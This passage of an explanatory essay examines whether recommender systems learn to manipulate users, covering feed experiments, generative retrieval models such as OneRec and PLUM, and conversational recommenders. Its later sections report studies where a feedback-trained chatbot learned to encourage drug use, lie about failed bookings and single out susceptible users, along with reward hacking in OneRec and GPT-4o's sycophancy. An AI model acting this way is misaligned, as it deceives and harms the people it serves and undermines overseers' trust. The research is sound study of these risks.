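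However, the bandit is an imperfect comparison because it also polarises partisan users, though by accident. Ten random picks include about three articles from the opposing side. A better test would follow Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation and train the same algorithm on users whose preferences never change. They don't report such a test, although the centrist user partly serves as one. Even without it, the long series of right-wing articles shown to left-wing users is hard to explain except by its effect on later clicks.

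Kasirzadeh and Evans built the simulation so that opposing articles polarise users, so it can't show that such articles polarise real people. They based this rule, which they describe as greatly simplified, on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. In the simulation, the effects never fade and nothing outside the feed influences users, so an early change in a user keeps benefiting the recommender until the end of the episode. With real users, the benefit would probably not last as long.

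### What happens when researchers rearrange real feeds

Researchers can now test some of this on real people without a platform's help, by using a browser extension that reorders a volunteer's feed as it loads. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and the final version appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

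A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those that contained at least four. After three days without changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down one group's feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts collected from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

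Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People whose feeds had fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those with more flagged posts were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Anger and sadness, measured by questions inside the feed, also changed by about four or five points on a 100-point scale, but surveys after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

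The first experiment only reordered posts that X had already selected. In the second, the extension added flagged posts, about 11 a day on average, or about 76 over the week. A ranker, as defined earlier, could do the same, because a service that chooses from its whole catalogue can show anyone any existing post.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. Between September 2024 and February 2025, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05) on an index of how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100.

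Two of the alternatives only changed the order of posts and comments. One promoted those that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and had no statistically significant effect on polarisation. The other also demoted content such as insults and moral outrage, and reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. The two results did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear that the demotions helped. Across all five alternatives, Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

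A third alternative, which bears on the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, added posts from 95 news sources with varied political leanings, and polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment that Stray and colleagues cite, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side, and polarisation also fell slightly. Opposing content may therefore make people more or less partisan depending on the content and the reader. A ranker that copied the simulated strategy could easily make users less partisan, when the strategy succeeded in the simulation by making them more so.

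### Effects that outlast the feed

Earlier experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation: switching an algorithm off may not undo what it did while it was on.

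In an experiment in the summer of 2023, 4,965 American users of X were assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views about policy and current events. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Participants who switched in the other direction showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

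The algorithm promoted posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. These accounts stay on a person's follow list, so their posts keep appearing even in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the makeup of participants' chronological feeds after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would be nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

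This explanation for the asymmetry is plausible but not certain. People had chosen their original feed settings themselves, so the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The switch also changed both which posts people saw and their order. X's 2023 algorithm may not resemble other platforms' algorithms or the one X uses today.

A follow list can also preserve the effects of a myopic ranker. Suppose the ranker recommends a baking channel to Ines and she follows it. She watches more baking, enjoys it more and clicks on more of it, so the ranker recommends still more. This is preference amplification, a loop in which a service shows people what they already like and they come to like it more. Piccardi and colleagues describe the political version as a major hypothesis about how feeds polarise people, though the evidence for it is mixed.

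Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation doesn't cleanly separate amplification from tampering. A myopic ranker that trains on people whose tastes have already narrowed will learn different click rates than if their tastes had stayed fixed. If its recommendations change as a result, that counts as exploitation under the definition, even though its objective didn't reward narrowing anyone's tastes. Even if the strong form of the restricted-action-space argument were true, users would still be exposed to amplification, because the argument only rules out dangerous goals.

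### How far three actions go

For user tampering to occur in a real service, recommendations must change people, and the changed people must then produce more reward. The field experiments provide evidence for the first, with small effects, but much less for the second. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time on X. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, and any of these changes could come from the posts themselves rather than from changes in people's opinions.

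The hypothetical in *Agent Incentives* suggests a way to tell the difference. Researchers could change one group's feeds for some weeks, then show that group and a control group the same posts and compare their clicks. None of the three experiments reports such a comparison or shows a recommender learning to influence people because doing so increased its reward. In two of them, researchers chose the rankings, and the third compared feed settings that X already offered.

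The simulation nevertheless refutes premise 5 as a claim about all rankers, since a series of recommendations from a tiny catalogue increased later reward by polarising users. The recommender could have done this to partisan users even without the centrist source, by recommending the opposing side first and their own side afterwards. The number of actions was not the deciding factor, because the recommender had the same three actions with the centrist user, but none of them could change that user's preferences, and the learned policy did not use the polarising strategy.

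The simulation does not refute premise 3, but it does little to support it. No sequence of 30 articles could gain the simulated recommender more computing power or stop an engineer from retraining it, because the simulated world contains no computers or engineers. In the real world, a service that can shift political opinions might shift opinions about how governments should regulate it. For a ranker to learn to do this, its training would have to connect the articles it showed to millions of voters with a change in the law years later, and then with its own reward. The simulated recommender only had to connect an article with the same person's clicks a few steps later.

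## Generative retrieval and its item codes

Some large platforms have begun to replace parts of their retrieval and ranking stages with "generative" models. The term usually describes how a model picks an existing video or post, not software that makes new ones. An ordinary retrieval model turns Ines's history into a list of numbers, holds a similar list for every video, and searches for the videos whose numbers best match hers. A generative retrieval model instead writes out the code of a video in the catalogue piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) describes this as predicting item identifiers "rather than scoring the full catalog".

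### From a video to three codes

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced semantic IDs of this kind to recommendation with a system called TIGER, which was tested on Amazon reviews of beauty products, toys and sports goods. In TIGER, a text encoder turns a product's title, price, brand and category into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for similar products. A smaller network then compresses the list to 32 numbers.

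The next step, quantisation, replaces those numbers with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. TIGER works in layers. It finds the nearest entry in one codebook, subtracts it, and looks up the remainder, called the residual, in the next codebook. If rₙ is the residual at layer n and e(cₙ) is the entry for the chosen code cₙ, then

rₙ₊₁ = rₙ − e(cₙ)

Suppose the embedding of the bread lesson had only two numbers, (8.3, 2.6). The nearest entry in the first codebook is number 12, which is (8, 3), so the residual is (0.3, −0.4). The entry nearest to that residual in the second codebook is number 5, which is (0.5, −0.5), leaving a new residual of (−0.2, 0.1). The entry nearest to this one in the third codebook is number 40, which is (−0.2, 0.2). The lesson's semantic ID is therefore (12, 5, 40). The three entries add up to (8.3, 2.7), which is close to the original embedding.

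Early codes capture broad differences and later codes capture finer ones, so similar items tend to share the beginning of their IDs. An item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should be more similar to (10, 21, 40) than to (10, 23, 32). Shared codes let a model apply what it has learned about old items to a new one that nobody has clicked on.

Rounding also loses information, so two items can end up with the same codes. TIGER adds an extra number to tell them apart, giving, for example, (12, 24, 52, 0) and (12, 24, 52, 1). *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative retrieval system at YouTube in which 96.7% of videos have a unique ID.

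Newer codes also depend on user behaviour. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes codes built from a video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames. Before quantising the embeddings, the engineers train the encoder to produce similar ones for videos that appeal to the same users. Two videos with little in common on screen can therefore have similar codes if the same people watch both.

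### Predicting the next video

Engineers write each user's history as one long string of codes and train the model to predict the codes of the next item. PLUM starts from Gemini, Google's language model, and its input mixes codes with words and with numbers such as watch time.

Training on YouTube's own data helped more than general language training. Each model's score was how often the next video a person watched was among its ten best guesses. A model with neither kind of preparation scored 0.19. Starting from the language model raised this to 0.23, while further training on watch histories and video descriptions raised it to 0.27 without the language model and 0.28 with it.

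When Ines opens the app, the model uses beam search, which keeps several partial sequences at once, because the most probable first code may not begin the most probable full sequence. Suppose it keeps two, and the most probable first codes are 12, with a probability of 0.5, and 30, with 0.3. The best continuation of 12 is (12, 5), with a total probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The best continuation of 30 is (30, 2), with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is now ahead. If the best final code has a probability of 0.9 after (12, 5) and 0.5 after (30, 2), the bread lesson at (12, 5, 40) finishes first, with 0.18 against 0.12. OneRec generates 512 candidates for each request.

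A table then converts each finished sequence into a video.

### Codes that name nothing

OneRec uses three layers of 8,192 codes each, which allows 8,192³, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹, different sequences. Even on a platform with a billion videos, each with its own sequence, only about one sequence in 550 would correspond to a video. For the million videos on Ines's service, it would be about one in 550,000.

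A trained model avoids most sequences that match no item because it was trained only on real ones. After PLUM's final training, fewer than 5% of the sequences it produces match no video. The simplest remedy is to look up every sequence and discard the invalid ones, but this wastes computation and works badly when the operator wants to recommend only a small part of the catalogue, such as items in stock.

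Constrained decoding blocks invalid sequences as the model generates them. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three codes in each of three layers, where the only permitted sequences, (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 3), form a tree. No permitted sequence starts with 2, so the software sets the probability of 2 to zero at the first step. If the model picks 3 first, the second code must be 1 and the third can be 2 or 3.

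Checking such a tree on an ordinary processor added about 31 milliseconds to every step, which was too slow for YouTube. Su and colleagues stored the tree as a matrix that AI chips can read quickly, which cut the delay to 0.033 milliseconds. In one use, they restricted a model to about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days, and every video it recommended came from that set. In a live test on a feed of short videos, views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%, and the click-through rate rose by 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.29%).

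The permitted list is separate from the model, so engineers can change it without retraining. A service could use the same model with one list for children and another for adults.

### From TIGER to production

TIGER was a small model, with about 13 million parameters, tested only on past data. In 2024, Jiaqi Zhai, Lucy Liao and colleagues at Meta published *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, which introduced the HSTU design. Its subtitle refers to "trillion-parameter sequential transducers", very large models that turn one sequence into another. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists the TIGER and HSTU papers among the work that recast recommendation as generating a sequence.

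Industrial systems differ in how much of the older cascade they replace. OneRec combines retrieval and ranking in one model, and by June 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. PLUM replaces less of the cascade at YouTube, where it adds candidates to a pool that later stages still rank. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Kwai Brazil, where generative retrieval supplies 57% of the videos people see but separate ranking and re-ranking stages remain.

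Shopping services have adopted the method too. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends it to products, short videos and live streams in Kuaishou's shopping service. *UniRec* (2026) reports a deployment on Shopee, and *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes one on the Chinese marketplace 1688. Kuaishou has also added a slower reasoning model to OneRec in part of its local-services business, and *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) reports revenue gains from a ten-day test there.

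A recommender can use semantic IDs or a language model without doing generative retrieval. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed semantic IDs into ordinary ranking models as a description of each item. LinkedIn uses a language model to summarise each member's profile and posting history, then matches existing posts to the summary by topic, job title, industry and other factors, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*. The summary is new text, but the system uses it to choose posts. Mehrotra (2026), in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*, reports that Meta credits newer AI recommendation systems with increasing the time people spend on Instagram. However, a system can get better at predicting what someone will watch without generating item codes.

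### What the companies measured

The teams that built these systems also ran the live tests, and they chose different comparisons:

| Source | Platform | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | YouTube | Existing system with more candidates from its best older retrieval model | Views +0.80% for long videos, +0.39% for Shorts |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite | Older multi-stage system | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
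| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite | First version of OneRec | Time in app +0.467% and +0.741% |
| *UniRec* | Shopee | Older multi-stage system | Orders +4.76%, value of sales +5.60% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil | OneRec with a single decoder | Time per device +0.37% |
| *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* | 1688 | Traditional recommender | Value of sales +25.3% |

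The figure for 1688 has a 95% confidence interval from 21.6% to 29.0%. It compares two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of generating item codes. The new training method raised sales by 3.4% compared with the platform's existing generative recommender, with an interval from 0.8% to 6.1%.

The OneRec gains came from a version in which a second model scored the generated candidates and selected the best. Without that selection, time in the app rose by only 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, both below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant. Likes and follows fell by between 2% and 3%. One generative model could roughly match a complicated cascade at about a tenth of the operating cost, but it needed something much like a ranking stage to do better.

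### Reward and horizon

OneRec first learns to predict the videos that Kuaishou's older recommender showed people. A model trained only to imitate that recommender would have trouble surpassing it, so the engineers add reinforcement learning.

In the first version of OneRec, the current model generates 512 videos for each user in a 1% sample. A separate reward model estimates how the user would respond to each video, and combines clicks, likes, long views and other responses into one score. The training then compares each video with the others in its group:

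Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here rᵢ is the score of video i. If three videos for Ines scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their values of A would be about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training makes the model more likely to write the codes of the 0.6 video and less likely to write those of the 0.2 video.

Pushing down the probability of low-scoring videos also made many other valid codes about as improbable as invalid ones, and fewer than half of the generated sequences still corresponded to a video. The engineers added a reward for valid sequences. When they gave it only to the five most probable sequences out of 128, those five soon became valid every time, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. Rewarding five sequences picked at random instead brought the overall rate to 95%. Although the model's outputs were just item codes, it had improved only where the reward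 applied.

The reward model's scores could also be misleading. In one comparison, a change to the training raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes this to slight reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without equally improving what the score is supposed to measure.

OneRec-V2 can learn from real viewing instead. It compares the time a person spent on a video with the time that person spent on earlier videos of similar length. If Ines watches 40 seconds of a one-minute bread lesson, and she spent 40 seconds or less on 90% of those earlier videos, the lesson scores 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get A = 1, videos that users marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

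By then OneRec served enough people to learn from its own recommendations. Tests on Kuaishou compared models trained with this reward against the first version of OneRec. Training only on the older system's recommendations reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When the training data also included OneRec's own recommendations, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Learning from its own results also exposes the model to the feedback loop that causes preference amplification.

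However, neither version of the reward extends beyond the video being scored. Apart from the safeguards that keep training stable, the objective is an average over generated videos of

[π(oᵢ | u) / π_old(oᵢ | u)] · Aᵢ

where u is the user's recorded state, oᵢ is a video, and the fraction compares its probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. The formula contains no reward from Ines's next visit. The model takes several steps to write one video's codes, but across visits it is myopic, so this objective gives it no incentive for user tampering.

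The V2 reward would give a weak incentive for some kinds of influence even with a longer horizon. If Ines began to watch every video for longer, later videos would be scored against her new habits, and only a quarter of each batch can earn a positive value. The change would therefore bring no lasting increase in her scores, although making her dislike fewer videos still could.

OneRec's engineers choose between versions of the model using longer-term outcomes than its training objective covers. They keep the versions that do well on total time in the app and on a seven-day measure of how long users stay active. They could also add such a measure to the reward without changing the item codes.

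YouTube's PLUM uses a simpler method. It learns to predict videos that people clicked on, and a handcrafted reward for each click determines how often that example appears in training. How far ahead it optimizes depends on what engineers include in that reward. In OneMall, the ranking model supplies the reward for training the retrieval model, so the two stages have more similar objectives, though they remain separate.

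### The same videos, found differently

A generative retrieval system that shows only existing items is still a ranker, so premise 2 of the restricted-action-space argument holds. A sequence that matches no video has no effect on Ines, because the software either discards it or prevents the model from generating it. There are 5.5 × 10¹¹ possible sequences, but the system can show her only the million existing videos.

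The codes don't help with premise 3 or premise 5 either. A recommender can't buy a server or block an engineer's correction by generating a video's code unless it could already do so by showing the video. Likewise, a recommender that polarised users by ordering articles could also polarise them by generating the articles' codes.

In practice, though, users may see a different part of the catalogue. The PLUM paper counted how many distinct videos made up 95% of what each retrieval model showed users. PLUM's count was 2.6 times that of the older model for long videos and 13.2 times for Shorts. The older model could in principle have recommended those videos too, but rarely did.

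Combining the stages also lets a reward influence retrieval. In a cascade, a user never sees a video that retrieval leaves out, even if the ranking model would score it highly. OneRec's reward trains the model that searches the whole catalogue, so it can make that video more likely to appear. A badly chosen reward could likewise promote the wrong videos from anywhere in the catalogue. Repurposed clips from content farms had become more common under OneRec, so Kuaishou lowered the reward for these clips once their share passed a target. Their exposure fell by 9.59% while watch time held steady.

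Earlier recommenders use predicted codes to look up videos, whereas *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to guide the production of new ones. With such a system, the catalogue no longer limits what a user can see.

PLUM relies partly on surrounding software to restrict its output. Before its final training for retrieval, the model could write ordinary text as well as item codes. YouTube's retrieval system accepts only sequences that map to a video, so none of that text reaches Ines. He et al. suggest generating codes and natural language together as future work.

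## Conversational recommenders that speak in free text

A conversational recommender names items from a catalogue, shows the user free text written by its model, and lets the user reply. By contrast, YouTube's generative retrieval system discards anything its model writes that isn't the code of a video.

### One turn of a conversation

Suppose the video service adds a chat window, and Ines types, "I'd like to bake something on Saturday, but I only have an hour." The language model receives her message in a longer text that also contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps a summary of what she has watched.

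A million video descriptions won't fit into the model's prompt, so the model uses a search tool. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a small working example built for a catalogue of 5,495 e-books. Whenever the chatbot wrote a search query, the tool compared the query's embedding with those of the books and returned the five closest matches.

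For Ines, the model might search for "quick bread without a long rise" and get back five videos, including the bread lesson. It chooses two to recommend and writes its reply one token at a time. The app adds the thumbnails. Ines's next message becomes part of the text the model receives on the following turn.

Like a ranker, the conversational model chooses items and puts them in order, but it also makes other choices, such as whether to search at once or ask a question first, what to search for, and how to describe what it finds. The search query can matter as much as the reply. "Quick bread" and "no-bake desserts" are both reasonable searches for Ines, but they return different videos, and she may never see which query the model used.

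### What a reply adds to a list

A conversational recommender writes its own text and can tailor it to the reader, whereas a list of recommended videos shows titles that the videos' creators wrote.

A conversational recommender can ask users questions. A ranker might need weeks of clicks to infer that Ines avoids recipes requiring a mixer, whereas a chatbot can ask whether she owns one. Her answer improves the recommendations, but the question also affects what she thinks about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines the choice of questions as a way to favour a sponsor. If Ines were shopping for a mixer, an assistant that asked how quiet it should be but never asked about her budget would help whoever sells quiet, expensive mixers. The study used simulated shoppers, so its results don't show how real ones would respond.

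In a reply, the recommender can also give reasons and frame facts. It could describe the same bread lesson with "It takes only 50 minutes" or "it will use up nearly your whole hour". Comparisons give it even more room to influence the user. A ranked list leaves items out without making any claim about them. If the recommender writes "These are the only two you could finish in an hour", it is making a claim about every item it left out, and Ines would have to search the catalogue herself to check it.

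Finally, the recommender can use a reply to ask Ines to do something it cannot do itself, such as turn on notifications, pay for the premium plan or connect her calendar. If she follows the advice, the recommender has indirectly caused effects it could not cause alone. Some of these actions also change what the recommender can do later. According to Engadget's *YouTube now lets you offload your playlist curation to AI*, one of YouTube's newer features works only for people who have turned on their search and watch history. If a reply persuaded Ines to turn on such a setting, the recommender would have more information to use from then on.

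Free text weakens premise 3 of the restricted-action-space argument, the claim that no series of lists can help a ranker gain resources, keep running or avoid correction. A recommender that can only list baking videos would struggle to get people to complain about a planned change to it, but one that writes text could ask them to. The sales chatbot in Turner's exchange with Ofer would have gained control of other computers in the same way, through a customer who did what it asked.

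Most people would ignore a strange request from a video service, but if the service sent it to ten million users and one in a thousand complied, ten thousand people would carry it out. Whether a recommender would ever make such a request depends on its objective and training as well as its reach.

### What grounding limits

Operators can restrict a conversational recommender by grounding its replies, which means requiring it to base them on retrieved items. A simple version discards any item that the search tool did not return, so the chatbot can't recommend a video it made up.

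Engineers can list every valid item code but not every acceptable sentence, so grounding restricts which items the model can recommend far more than what it writes about them. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote certain real books, the chatbots embellished descriptions of those books 43 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books. Outright fabrication was rarer, with a difference of 3 points.

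An operator could also check each claim against the item's description. That would catch a false running time for the bread lesson, but not a leading question or the omission of a better video.

The retrieved material may be slanted too. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the advertising trade body IPA, describes how the magazine *TIME* creates articles for AI systems to read, including sponsored information. A chatbot's summary of such an article may omit the "sponsored" label. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked *TIME*'s sponsored content for this sort of reason. A chatbot that relied on this content could summarise it accurately and still give a biased recommendation.

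### Prompted feeds

Some new products described as conversational accept free text but write little of it. With YouTube's custom feeds, for example, a viewer types a request such as "15-minute HIIT workouts that don't need any equipment and zero jumping", and YouTube builds a feed to match. The viewer can edit the request later to get a different feed.

YouTube first let some users tell an AI chatbot what they wanted to see (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). In September 2026, it announced a full version for phones, the web and televisions. By late October, viewers could keep three custom feeds, or eight with a Premium subscription (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feature was available only in English to signed-in viewers in the United States, and YouTube was still tracking its effect on creators'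 views and revenue.

The restricted-action-space argument depends more on what the recommender outputs than on what the user types. If Ines types a paragraph and gets back a list of existing videos, the recommender is still a ranker. It has better information about what she wants but no new way to influence her.

Netflix's AI Discover, a new tab in its television app, comes slightly closer to a conversational recommender. Netflix began offering it to a small group of American subscribers on 3 November 2026. Mediasat's *Netflix tests AI-powered recommendations in its TV app* (2026) says the tab is not a chatbot. A viewer picks a theme such as "Something Light" or "Quick Watches", sees matching titles and can then choose narrower themes. A button beside each title lets the viewer keep or reject the recommendation.

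AI generates the themes for each viewer. What's on Netflix's *Netflix Launches AI Discover* describes a demonstration in which choosing "Quick Watches" led to further options such as "Workplace Comedies". Netflix also promises to explain its results. The system therefore writes labels and short explanations, which can influence how viewers see a film, but unlike a chatbot it can't hold a discussion or ask for a favour. Engadget's *Netflix thinks AI might save you from scrolling aimlessly* reports that Netflix tested a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology when it redesigned its app in 2025.

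General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are the more important case. They recommend products in ordinary conversation, and their replies can include every kind of influence described above.

### Training on users' approval

The evidence about these systems supports three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that text from a language model can persuade people. The second is that training a model on users' reactions makes it more manipulative, even without instructions to manipulate. The third is that a recommender now in use has learned to manipulate people through such training. Experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade people are evidence only for the first claim.

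Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model decided how each user would rate the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

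There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In the second, users asked about politics. In the third, users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see that it had. In the fourth, users asked whether to try something harmful, then acted on the answer before giving further ratings.

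Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political opinions and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, so that more users went ahead with them. The simulation gave those users a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it includes every step needed for an instrumental goal, from a message to a person's action to a later reward.

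A later, more realistic version of the therapy conversations assumed that most users would reward sound advice. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

A calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose a reply earns 1 point if the user likes it and loses 1 point otherwise. Giving everybody sound advice would average 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points, and giving everybody harmful encouragement would average −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can average 1, which is only 0.04 more than sound advice for everybody. Someone who looked at average satisfaction would hardly notice that gain, but within the small group the average rises from −1 to 1.

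Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training, but it helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. The filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models.

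These conversations had only one or two chatbot replies, and the political and therapy chatbots earned their reward immediately. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender needed a long horizon to gain reward from polarising users, but a chatbot can influence somebody and get a good rating for it in a single exchange. A short horizon is therefore less of a safeguard for a system that writes text, at least if the reward comes from the person reading.

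Some of what the chatbot learned was not user tampering, because the therapy users already wanted to do something harmful and the chatbot only had to encourage them. Longer horizons would have given more scope for tampering. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much.

The study's main weakness is that language models simulated the users. Real people might not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues reply that only a few would need to, which is a fair point given the 2% result. But the simulation cannot show how many such people there are or whether a chatbot could identify them from real conversations.

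### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

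Users' approval helped to train the updated model and then helped to persuade OpenAI to release it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against that result. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. As with OneRec, the choice between versions can reward something that the training does not.

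The episode is better evidence than a simulation in that it involved real users and a real product. It is weaker in that OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. The chatbot in the simulation singled out susceptible people. OpenAI does not report that its model did this, although the company had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

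ChatGPT was also acting as a general assistant here, but a recommender trained on ratings of its replies could be affected in the same way. If Ines gave a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot praised her taste, the chatbot could learn to praise whatever she had already decided to watch.

### Persuasion against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that text from language models can persuade real people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

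The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. They changed people's ratings by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger than theirs (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Much of this advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems could write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited an AI system to human message length and speed. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that beat them.

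In this case, restricting the form of a system's output reduced its influence. The restricted version could still say almost anything, but not as much in one conversation. It remained as persuasive as some very good human debaters, so a word limit would be only a partial safeguard for a chatbot.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. If fact-checking restricted a chatbot to true statements, the chatbot would mislead people less often but might change their minds just as effectively.

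In the fourth experiment, the AI systems also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. So text can get some people to act, which matters more for a system's reach than changing their stated opinions.

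These effects faded. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, there was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments tested single conversations, but a recommender that talks to Ines every evening could renew its influence before it wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

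The participants were paid, and half of the conversations about opinions lasted at least 14 minutes. Few people would give a shopping assistant that much attention while it argued for a product. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, so the experiments don't test whether training on feedback would lead a model to do the same unprompted.

### Sponsored recommendations

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is closer to ordinary recommendation. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from the catalogue described earlier. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

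The chatbots showed books in a row that users could swipe through. In one version, sponsored books came first but the chatbot described every book neutrally. In another, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. A third version added a warning with "Sponsored" labels, and a fourth added an instruction to hide the persuasion.

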